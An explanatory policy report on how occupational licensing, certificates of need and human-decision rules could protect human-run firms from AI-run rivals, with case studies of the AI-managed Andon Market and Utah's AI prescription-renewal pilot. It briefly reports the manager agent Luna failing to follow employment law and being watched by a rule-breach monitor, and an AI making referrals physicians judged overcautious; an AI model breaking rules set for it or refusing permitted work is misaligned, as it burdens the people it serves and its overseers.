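# Licensing, liability and human-decision rules as protection for human-run organizations against AI-run competitors

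## How law can keep a less efficient organization in business

Many laws reserve certain work, posts or decisions for humans, and others hold someone liable when work goes wrong. Legislators wrote most of these laws to protect patients, investors, tenants or defendants, long before anyone expected AI to manage a company. As AI systems take over more of the management of businesses, these laws could also allow firms and agencies run by people to survive competition from AI-run rivals, even where the rivals are cheaper or better.

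An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make the operating and management decisions, whoever owns it. In a human-run organization, people make those decisions, though they may use AI tools extensively.

### Selection among organizations

Competition acts as a kind of selection on organizations. If two firms sell the same product and one can make it for less, that firm can grow by cutting its price to take the other's customers, or by keeping its price and spending the extra profit on new branches. The higher-cost firm sells less each year until it can no longer cover rent and wages, and then it closes. No one has to plan or want this outcome. Higher quality at the same price has much the same effect as lower cost.

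A firm can also survive while its old way of working disappears, because an owner who sees a rival do well under a different kind of management can copy it. A family business that hands its decisions to an AI system, for example, stays in business but is no longer human-run. Public agencies have no prices for a rival to undercut, but a legislature can produce a similar result by moving their budget to a cheaper contractor.

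Subsidies, customers' habits, a scarce location, a patient owner or the law can stop competition from eliminating a less efficient organization. Some AI risk researchers fear that without any such protection, competition would slowly take control of the economy away from humans. Business people have a narrower version of this worry. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Lukas Petersson, co-founder of the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, as telling a conference of chief operating officers that the danger to established firms would come from "AI-first companies that basically have no humans in them at all". Petersson is not neutral, as his company has since opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company autonomously (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

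### From AI as a tool to AI as a manager

AI control of an organization comes in degrees. At the low end, the AI system is a tool that drafts letters or forecasts sales, and a person decides how to use the output. At the next level, the system recommends a decision and a person approves it. That approval may be real, or it may be nominal sign-off by someone who lacks the time, information or incentive to disagree. Where AI acts as manager, it makes the decisions and carries them out, and people step in only when something breaks. At the extreme, no person would have the authority to overrule it.

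Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, is a much-reported example of AI as manager. It opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, then gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It held about 20 job interviews by video call, with its camera off, and rejected computer science students because they lacked retail experience.

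People own Andon Market and hold its legal obligations. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes the shop as a subsidiary of a company called Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns outright. Andon Labs formally employs the clerks, who greet customers and restock shelves, and guarantees their pay. It also obtained the shop's permits, and its staff sort out the wages when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A monitoring program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule.

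It is disputed how much Luna decides. Petersson speaks of businesses without a single human decision-maker. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog written thirteen days after the opening, Luna lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved beforehand, and says it turns to "the Board" when a tool fails or the strategy is unclear. An AI system's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and visitors came away with a different impression. Slashdot reproduces the conclusion of a reporter from the news site SFGate that humans still rubber-stamp whatever Luna decides. It also quotes a clerk, Felix, who told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Felix sometimes ignores Luna's instructions when following them would leave the sales floor unattended.

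The shop dismissed a worker for the first time in August 2026. The worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and the lateness went on for months. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna therefore seems to act as a manager over greeting cards but more like an adviser over dismissals. An AI's degree of control depends more on the kind of decision than on the firm, which matters for the law because a rule can reserve one decision to people and leave the rest of the business to AI.

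Luna is also not yet a cheap manager. After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, the AI had cost about $20,000, and some $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, bzh.life reports. Its takings averaged roughly $130 a day. These figures probably understate the shop's costs. It had spent about $60,000 (the $40,000 missing from the budget plus the takings), and five months of rent at $7,500 a month would absorb $37,500 of that. After the AI bill, only $2,500 would remain for stock and the wages of two full-time clerks, so Andon Labs must be covering some of the costs from elsewhere.

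### Where the law can stand in the way

An AI-run competitor can meet legal barriers of several kinds, which differ in the question they settle:

- Who may do the work? An occupational licence is a legal permission, held by an individual, without which nobody may do certain work for pay.
- Who may open a business? A certificate of need is a permit to open or enlarge a facility, and the regulator grants it only on finding that the area needs one. Other permits come in a fixed number.
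- Who may direct the organization? Company law sets conditions on who can be a director, and directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for someone else's benefit.
- Who must decide? A human-decision mandate is a rule that a human must make, approve or be able to review a certain decision. Some decisions of courts and public agencies belong to officials in a similar way.
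- Who must pay? Liability law makes someone compensate those whom a product or service harms, and insurers charge for carrying that risk.

A shop that sells candles faces few of these legal barriers. Its legal problems have been with ordinary employment law. Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow that law unless the workers themselves watched out for it, according to etailment, which cites a report in *Spiegel*. Petersson's forecast of when AI could replace the people who run a business suggests how much more the barriers might matter elsewhere. He gave zero years for vending machines, about two for a company like Walmart and about five for health care. Lichtenberg attributes the differences to regulatory complexity and physical unpredictability rather than to a lack of intelligence. The forecasts are a founder's guesses at a conference, and they do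 not separate the effect of law from that of the physical work. Still, Petersson wants to sell AI management, and even he expects the most heavily regulated of the three industries to hold out longest.

### Jobs, owners and control

"Protection from AI" can mean that people keep their jobs, that existing owners keep their businesses, or that people keep control of what an organization does. A rule may achieve one of these and do nothing for the others.

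Andon Market has human jobs without much human management. A law that required every shop to employ two clerks would protect the clerks' jobs, but Luna could still set their shifts. A company could also keep a person in charge while losing almost everyone who used to work under that person. Petersson told the same conference that he did not expect the chief operating officer of the future to have many colleagues.

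A rule that protects a firm's owners does not necessarily keep the firm under human control. If a town's regulator allows only ten clinics, the limit shelters the ten existing owners from every newcomer, whether run by people or AI systems, but it does not require those owners to keep human managers. An owner could put an AI system in charge, lay off the administrators and keep the permit. An AI-run company could also buy one of the clinics, if the permit passes with the sale. The rule preserves human control only if it prohibits AI management itself or makes it more expensive, for existing firms as well as new ones.

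### The survival condition

A little arithmetic shows how large that cost has to be. Let H be the human-run firm's cost for each unit it sells, and A the AI-run rival's cost for the same unit before any legal burden. Let t be the compliance cost: the extra cost per unit that a legal rule imposes on the AI-run rival but not on the human-run firm. Taxes and safety rules that fall equally on both do not count. The rival cannot sell below A + t for long without losing money, and the human-run firm cannot sell below H. The human-run firm therefore survives on price if

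H ≤ A + t.

If H is larger than A + t, the rival can set a price between the two and profit on every sale, while the human-run firm would lose money by matching it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that H is 100, A is 60 and t is 50. The rival's full cost is 110, so the human-run firm is protected by a margin of 10, although it is far less efficient. If A falls by 30% in a year, to 42, the rival's full cost drops to 92 and the same legal burden no longer protects the human-run firm. Lawmakers would have to raise t to at least 58 to restore the protection. After another year at that pace, A would be 29.4 and t would have to be at least 70.6.

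Each barrier short of H thus has an expiry date, which depends on how fast A falls. With H fixed at 100 and A falling from 60 by 30% a year, the dates are these:

| Compliance cost t | Lowest A at which the barrier still protects | Time until A falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | about 6 months |
| 80 | 20 | about 3 years |
| 95 | 5 | about 7 years |
| 100 | 0 | never |

If A falls to zero, the condition becomes H ≤ t, so the legal burden alone must cost the rival at least as much as the human-run firm spends in total. An outright ban acts as an infinite t, because the rival cannot sell lawfully however low A falls.

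The same inequality applies to an incumbent deciding whether to replace its human managers with AI. The switch lowers its unit cost from H to A but adds t, the unit cost the rule imposes, so it saves money when A + t is less than H. If the rule exempts incumbents, t is zero for them and the switch saves money whenever A is less than H.

Both H and t can change. Human-run firms can buy AI tools too, and if these tools lower H from 100 to 80 while A falls to 42, a burden of 50 is then enough to protect them because it exceeds the gap of 38 between H and A. Part of that gap is the cost of keeping people in decision-making jobs.

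The compliance cost per unit can fall without any change in the law. If a rule costs an AI-run firm 5,000 a year in fees and legal advice, that is 50 per unit for a firm that sells 100 units a year but 50 cents for one that sells 10,000, so a fixed charge stops small rivals and has little effect on large ones. The cost can also fall when a professional who earns 50 an hour must approve each case. If proper review takes an hour, t is 50. If the professional clicks through twenty cases an hour, t is 2.50, and the rival in the example can sell at 62.50 against the human-run firm's 100. Nominal sign-off would then remove both the economic protection and the human judgment.

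The condition treats the two products as identical, but customers may prefer one for reasons other than price. If they would pay an extra amount v for the human-run firm's version, that firm survives if H ≤ A + t + v. A preference worth 8 would keep it in business in the year when A falls to 42. But v is negative where the AI-run firm does better work. If customers valued the AI-run version at 15 more, the barrier would not protect the human-run firm even at the starting values of 60 and 50.

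Andon Market offers some evidence that AI management can both inconvenience customers and attract them. The SFGate reporter had to buy a soda from Luna through a telephone receiver, and Luna misheard the name of the drink, while a clerk who could have sold it faster stood by. Some people visit because an AI runs the shop, though Luna conceded in a post that curiosity will not sustain a three-year lease. The shop also shows how weak competitive selection can be, since it stays open at a loss because Andon Labs wants the experiment. An AI-run rival with patient investors could similarly sell below A + t for long enough to ruin a human-run firm that satisfies the condition.

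The other large omission is evasion. A ban amounts to an infinite t only for firms that obey it. If inspectors catch one unlawful sale in fifty and the fine is 1,000, an operator who cares only about money faces an average cost of 20 per sale, half the 40 that the human-run firm in the example needs. Some firms can move abroad and serve the same customers from there. Others can put a person's name on the papers while an AI system manages the business. At Andon Market, people openly signed the lease, obtained the permits and became the clerks' legal employer, but Luna still chose the stock and set the prices. The same arrangement would satisfy any rule that requires only a human signature.

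## Occupational licences: who may do the work

Only a person can hold an occupational licence, so licensing can keep an AI system out of a job even where no law mentions AI. An AI system might pass a profession's examination, but it still could not apply for the licence.

### How a licence works

The legislature first reserves an activity. Medical practice acts in the United States reserve diagnosis, treatment and prescribing to physicians and a few related professions. In England, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six legal activities, including the conduct of litigation and speaking for a client in court, but leaves ordinary legal advice open to anyone. An English company could therefore let an AI system advise on contracts without a solicitor. Most US states reserve legal advice as well.

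Applicants for a licence usually complete a course and a period of supervised practice, then pass an examination. A board, often made up mainly of members of the profession, applies the standards, hears complaints and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Someone who does reserved work without a licence commits an offence. In California, unauthorized practice of law can bring up to a year in jail, and unlicensed practice of medicine a fine of up to $10,000. A licensed professional who lends their name to an unlicensed operator, or approves work without examining it, can lose their licence. This penalty matters a great deal to an AI firm that wants to hire a professional to sign its output, because the professional could lose their career.

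An occupational licence restricts who may do the work, but usually not who may manage it. An AI system like Luna, the shop manager in San Francisco, could set the prices, shifts and advertising of a dental clinic staffed entirely by licensed dentists. The clinic would be AI-run, but it would save money only on administration. Licensing becomes a serious obstacle when AI does the licensed work, or when a further rule requires professionals to own and direct the practice.

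### Effects on workers, prices and safety

The share of US workers in occupations covered by a licensing law rose from about 5% in 1950 to over 20% today, according to *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025). The paper records when each state began to license each of more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020, and weights each occupation by its share of national employment. Its figure includes everyone in a covered occupation, whether or not they hold a licence, but a separate survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that about 20% of workers hold one. Most of the growth came from new licensing laws, which states seldom repealed. Nearly four in five American workers are still in jobs that licensing does not protect.

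Economists usually estimate the effects of licensing by comparing the same occupation in states that license it and states that do not. *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019) compared areas on either side of state borders and found that a licence reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimated that moving an occupation from unlicensed to fully licensed raised wages by about 15% and cut employment by about 29%. Customers valued the service somewhat more, but not enough to offset the losses, most of which fell on workers who had to pay for the extra training. These estimates come from occupations that only some states license, so they are weak evidence about occupations that every state licenses, such as surgery.

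The evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used the staggered introduction of midwife licensing between 1900 and 1940 and found that it cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a platform for home repairs and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction. Satisfaction is a weak measure of safety, because a customer may not notice bad wiring for years. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) examined a case closer to the Utah dispute described below, comparing states by how much independence they gave nurse practitioners. It found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to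 16%, with no detectable effect on infant mortality.

Carollo and colleagues also find support for both the public-safety and self-interest explanations of licensing. States licensed jobs earlier and more widely where a mistake could seriously harm customers. But occupations that faced more competition from immigrants in the early twentieth century were also more likely to gain a licence, which suggests that established workers used licensing to keep newcomers out. Professions that face competition from AI have the same incentive to use licensing this way.

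Countries differ widely in how many workers they license. The United States licenses more of its workforce than Sweden, France, Italy or the United Kingdom, but less than Germany or Japan, according to new data from Jonathan Hartley and Morris Kleiner described on the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist. The underlying surveys vary enough that small differences between countries mean little. Rich countries do not consistently license more than poor ones. A company that wants to sell AI services could therefore face very different barriers in countries with similar incomes.

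A licence can also create the shortage that makes an AI substitute attractive. Taylor quotes figures from Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson showing that the American population over 64 grew by 140% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34%. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Medical schools have more than two applicants for each place, so a lack of interest does not explain the shortage. Patients who wait weeks for a doctor are more likely to accept an AI substitute, and politicians are more likely to allow it.

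### When the law requires a licensed human to do the work

If the law requires a human professional to do the work personally, an AI system cannot legally offer the service alone, however little it charges. In the survival condition, the compliance cost t is then infinite for a firm that obeys the law.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI to handle appointments and notes, and to draft treatment plans that the professional then reviews and approves. The AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

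The ban on AI conversing with clients protects human therapists more than the requirement that they approve treatment plans. Without the ban, one therapist could approve plans for hundreds of clients who talked only to a chatbot. Because a human must conduct each conversation, therapists' working hours limit how many clients they can serve, however good the software becomes.

But the act applies only to services that count as therapy. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. The maker of Ash, a therapy chatbot, closed its app to users in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators. Earkick, a competitor, described its product as a chatbot for self-care instead of an AI counsellor. Many people also consult general-purpose chatbots about their mental health, and these do not advertise therapy. The law can therefore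 protect therapists much more from rivals that call themselves therapists than from those that do not.

Older unauthorized-practice laws can have the same effect without mentioning AI. In January 2023 the American company DoNotPay dropped a plan for its chatbot to feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder, Joshua Browder, said state bar officials had threatened him with jail. But legislatures can remove this protection quickly. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that filled in wills and other legal forms, amounted to unauthorized practice of law. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly stated it was not a substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ruling.

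### When one licensed human may approve the AI's output

Many licensing laws let professionals use assistants and tools if they take responsibility for the result. An AI firm can then enter the market by hiring one licensed person, so the licence adds to the firm's costs but doesn't keep it out. The added cost per job depends on how much work that person can approve in a day.

Suppose a professional costs $800 a day and handles 20 matters a day alone, so licensed labour costs $40 per matter. If an AI system prepares the work and the same professional signs 200 matters a day, that cost falls by 90%, to $4. In an eight-hour day, the professional's time for each matter falls from 24 minutes to 2 minutes 24 seconds.

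A market with 20,000 matters a day would need 1,000 professionals under the old method and 100 under the new one. For all 1,000 to keep their jobs, lower prices would have to bring in ten times as many customers. If demand stayed the same, nine in ten of the jobs would disappear, even though the licence would still require a human signature on every file.

In this situation a licence can even put the traditional firm at a disadvantage, because it raises the price of labour and that firm uses more labour per matter. If licensing raises professional pay by 15%, as Kleiner and Soltas estimate for the occupations they studied, about $104 of the $800 daily cost is due to the licence. That adds $5.20 to each matter at the firm that works by hand and 52 cents at the AI firm.

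Limiting the number of approvals would restore much of the barrier. If the professional could sign no more than 40 matters a day, licensed labour would cost $20 per matter instead of $4. Many US states already limit how many technicians one pharmacist may supervise, so regulators know the idea. A limit also gives the signer more time to find mistakes. The discussion of laws that require human decisions covers how well people check AI output when they have that time.

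In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield AI as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide legal services mainly through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, starting with a letter that costs as little as £2 and going through the small claims court if necessary. The client must approve each step, and the system may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent precedents. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and only a sample later.

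A firm that charges £2 for a letter cannot pay for much of a solicitor's time, so its business depends on its plan to check only samples. The regulator accepted this partly because a client who would never hire a lawyer over a £500 invoice would otherwise write off the debt, and so has little to lose. AI firms may often enter licensed markets this way, by serving customers priced out by human professionals. At first they take little business from human-run firms, but the same systems could later handle larger claims.

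### Who may own the practice

Some professions also restrict ownership. Nearly every US state follows a version of the American Bar Association's Rule 5.4, which bars lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyers, letting them own part of a law firm or letting them direct a lawyer's professional judgment. Many states have a similar doctrine for medicine, which prevents ordinary corporations from owning medical practices or employing physicians. Where these rules apply, an investor-owned AI company cannot lawfully run a law firm or medical practice, even if licensed professionals do the work.

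Investors in health care found a way around the medical rule long before modern AI. A physician owns the practice on paper, and a separate management company supplies the premises, software, staff and billing for a fee. The management company may take most of the profit and strongly influence how the practice operates. An AI system could run that company as easily as a private equity firm does now. The workaround is not legally safe everywhere, since Oregon tightened its rules in 2025 to stop management companies from controlling practices this way.

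In January 2021, Arizona's Supreme Court abolished Rule 5.4, which barred non-lawyers from owning law firms, and created a licence for "alternative business structures", which non-lawyers may own. In 2025 the court approved a firm owned by the accounting group KPMG. Eudia, a legal AI company, also opened an Arizona law firm under the scheme that year. Each firm must appoint a lawyer to oversee compliance, and licensed people must still do or supervise the legal work. England has allowed outside owners on similar terms for over a decade.

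An AI company in Arizona can therefore raise money from investors, own the law firm and keep its profits, but it still needs licensed people. The cost of those people depends on how many matters each may sign. Ownership rules add a separate protection because they keep professionals in charge of the business as well as the casework, so repealing them weakens human control even if the licences remain.

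### Utah's waiver for AI prescriptions

Utah has gone further than Arizona by suspending part of the licence itself. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules for a single company if the agency that enforces them agrees, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The office's first agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI system asks patients about their symptoms and can refer them to a physician for a $39 video visit.

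Utah's pilot with Doctronic gives software permission to do work otherwise reserved to licensed humans. People run Doctronic, but an AI-run clinic would also need such permission. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the pilot the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions on prescription renewals.

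The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, grants two main kinds of relief for twelve months. Doctronic's AI may authorize a pharmacist to renew a patient's existing prescription, and the state's licensing division will not treat this as unlawful practice. The division will also not discipline a clinician who relies on the AI and serves only as the named prescriber, without dealing directly with the patient.

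Under ordinary licensing law, a physician who put their name on prescriptions without examining the cases could face discipline for unprofessional conduct. Utah suspended that threat for the named prescriber so that a physician's name could remain on each prescription while the AI did the work. Without this relief, a careful physician might have refused the role or demanded enough time to review every case, and either would have raised the company's costs.

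The waiver is otherwise narrow. Doctronic may renew only medicines on an approved list, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and may not start a new treatment or change a dose. The list had about 190 common drugs and excluded controlled substances and injections. Patients keep their right to sue, and the state can cancel the agreement at any time for any reason. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law, which still applies, technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, though the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

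The pilot has three phases:

- In phase one, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, the AI sends the renewal to the pharmacy and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
- In phase three, clinicians check only a random sample.

This description comes from the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two. If a clinician reviews every case afterwards, patients get their medicine sooner but the company needs as many clinician hours as before. With 10% sampling, it no longer needs most of those hours.

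Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at the start, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. At an assumed $150 an hour for a physician, $4 pays for 96 seconds of review and leaves nothing for software, insurance or identity checks. The company can charge so little during phase one only if the reviews are very short or investors cover the difference. The price is easier to sustain once physicians stop reviewing every case.

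### What the reviewing physicians found

Before the pilot, Doctronic relied on a study of its own system. In 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care is a different task from renewing medicine for a chronic illness, and the company's founders co-wrote the study.

The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports what the physicians thought of these decisions:

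| AI's decision | Physicians agreed | Physicians did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (72% of cases) | 91% | 9% wanted more information first |
| Refer to a physician (28% of cases) | 69% | 31% thought the referral overcautious |

When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides Utah officials prepared for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

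These figures are encouraging for an early test, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. For the 97% figure, a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Reviewing a sample of the approved renewals might have revealed more mistakes. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

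Agreement between the AI and the physician also doesn't show that a renewal is safe. If both see only what the AI collected, neither will notice a kidney problem that appears in another clinic's records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that the system's main source, a national record of dispensed prescriptions, omits laboratory results, blood pressure trends and doctors' notes, and that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. The office believes that the shorter drug list reduced the danger and that human practice is often no better informed, since covering physicians approve renewals from a queue and Utah pharmacists may already issue emergency refills from their own records.

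About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic used a published framework for rating medical risk and classed the reported disagreements between the AI and the physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot improved patients' health or access to medicine. A small trial in which physicians approve every renewal would be unlikely to reveal rare harms from a system that acts alone.

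The physician labour that the later phases could save can be roughly estimated from these figures. In phase one, a physician sees every request. Suppose that in phase three the AI still refers 28 of every 100 requests and physicians sample a tenth of the remaining 72. They would see about 35, a fall of 65%, compared with 90% if the AI referred none. If Doctronic also eliminated the referrals that physicians thought overcautious, they would see about 27. Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-founder and a physician, told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more renewals, but the state has said that it is in no hurry for this to happen. Physicians would therefore still have some work on difficult cases even after the law stops requiring their approval for the rest.

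### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system went live. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, because a physician may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects or stop a drug that no longer works. Patients who renew without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

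The state refused the next day. Mark Steinagel, who directs the licensing division, and Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and suggested that it had bypassed Utah's open-meetings law by agreeing on a letter outside a public meeting.

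The reply answered the objection to phase one better than the objection to the later phases, in which physicians would no longer approve each renewal beforehand. Physicians on the board could object, but the legal power lay with the head of the licensing division, who had already signed the waiver. A profession whose board controls enforcement would be in a stronger position, subject to the antitrust limits covered in the discussion of lobbying.

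Officials made changes after the dispute. In its May memorandum, the office proposed that Doctronic delete a statement in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". A cap on damages, which could be as low as $200, would no longer apply to claims over renewals in the pilot. The office also proposed laboratory tests and regular physician visits for patients on several riskier drugs, including blood thinners. It decided not to require access to a patient's full medical record, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and such a rule might exclude them. Doctronic would instead recommend that patients share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and would document why any patient declined both.

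In June, the American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wrote to the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed them to be safe (American College of Physicians, 2026). It accepted that AI could help with administrative work. But it argued that agreement rates alone could not establish safety, since an evaluation should also measure whether the system misses serious problems or treats some groups of patients worse than others. It also saw the cases in which physicians had wanted more information as a reason to keep physicians involved.

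Physicians have a financial interest in keeping prescription renewals, and Doctronic has one in automating them, but neither interest shows whether automated renewal is safe. The college's demand for independent evidence is reasonable. It would be less reasonable if it became a standard that no AI system could ever meet, since people who renew prescriptions from a queue do not have to meet it either.

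### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the launch. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company could originally apply to move on after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it must complete 250 in each group of medicines before that group can advance. (Becker's Hospital Review had described the test as 250 per class from the beginning.) The office must still approve the move. It has also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches.

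The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. The law allows extensions, but the office must decide on each one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (4 November 2026) reports that the state kept the programme but does not mention a formal extension or a move to phase two. The country's most advanced legal test of AI prescribing may therefore have finished its first year with a physician still approving every prescription renewal.

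Utah is nevertheless widening the experiment. Two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, have agreements for refills, and a third, Expect Fitness, may use AI to plan pelvic floor therapy. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that a fourth, Nolla Health, may go beyond renewals and issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Its app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face and chooses a treatment from a short list. To advance to the next phase, the AI's decisions must match those of reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time, and it must catch every warning sign that should stop a prescription.

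According to HealthDay, physicians approve Nolla's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then check at least 10% monthly. Each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. The app costs about $5 a month, excluding medicine, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The board has more influence than it had over Doctronic, but is using it to supervise AI prescribing rather than prevent it.

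The officials' slides for the board mention about 40 further proposals and several models for permanent rules. Under one model, an AI system would qualify much as a physician does, with federal evaluation in place of medical school, a "digital residency" under state supervision and the threat of discipline afterwards. This would end the legal advantage that human professionals now have. Each new physician needs years of training and a separate licence, while an AI system could qualify once and then treat any number of patients. The cost of its licence would be fixed, so for a company with a million patients the cost per patient would be very small.

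## Certificates of need and capped permits: who may open a business

Anyone who meets the standard can get an occupational licence, however many other people already hold one. But a company that satisfies every rule on safety and competence can still fail to get a certificate of need because the regulator thinks the area already has enough hospitals. Cities long limited taxis similarly, by fixing the number of permits. Either kind of limit can shut out an AI-run newcomer completely.

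### How a certificate of need works

In US states with such a law, a company must get the state's approval before it builds a hospital, adds beds or, in some states, buys certain expensive equipment. Most states review only projects above a set cost. The details vary, but North Carolina's procedure has the usual steps:

1. The state publishes a yearly plan that estimates how many more beds, operating rooms and machines each area needs.
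2. A company applies to fill one of those needs, pays a fee and describes its costs, its expected patients and its effect on existing services. If several companies want the same beds, the agency chooses between them.
3. Existing hospitals and members of the public can send in objections and speak at a hearing.
4. The agency approves the project, attaches conditions or refuses it, usually within five months.
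5. A rejected applicant has 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, and can then go to the state's appeals court. An existing hospital can appeal against an approval in the same way.

The agency tests need by considering whether the new services would fill a gap or go unused, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Repeal or Retool*. Suppose an area has 200 hospital beds, patients occupy 140 of them on an average day, and the state aims for 75% occupancy. The area then needs about 187 beds and has 13 too many. The agency would turn away a new hospital, even one that offered to treat patients at half the price.

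Existing hospitals have reason to object to a new competitor, and their right to appeal can delay it even when they lose. Allen reports in *R.I.'s FY 27 budget overhauls determination of need laws* that Rhode Island's old process let existing hospitals influence whether competitors entered the market. A company that builds without approval risks losing its operating licence, and some states can also fine it millions of dollars.

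### From federal requirement to state choice

New York passed the first certificate-of-need law in 1964. At the time, insurers and government programmes often paid hospitals whatever their care had cost, so a hospital could pass on the expense of a machine it rarely used. The National Health Planning and Resources Development Act of 1974 tied federal health money to state certificate-of-need programmes. Every state except Louisiana complied, according to *7 points on CON regulations over the years* in Becker's ASC Review. The threat of penalties was enough to persuade the states, although Congress repeatedly postponed the penalties and they never took effect.

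Congress repealed the act in 1986. By 2008, 14 states had dropped their programmes entirely. New Hampshire followed in 2016, and Florida repealed most of its requirements in 2019.

The National Conference of State Legislatures now counts 35 states and Washington, D.C., with certificate-of-need laws. The Cicero Institute's *Certificate of Need Playbook* (2025), a guide for legislators who want to repeal such laws, counts 41 states with "a form of" the law. The higher figure apparently includes states whose approval rules have much the same effect under another name.

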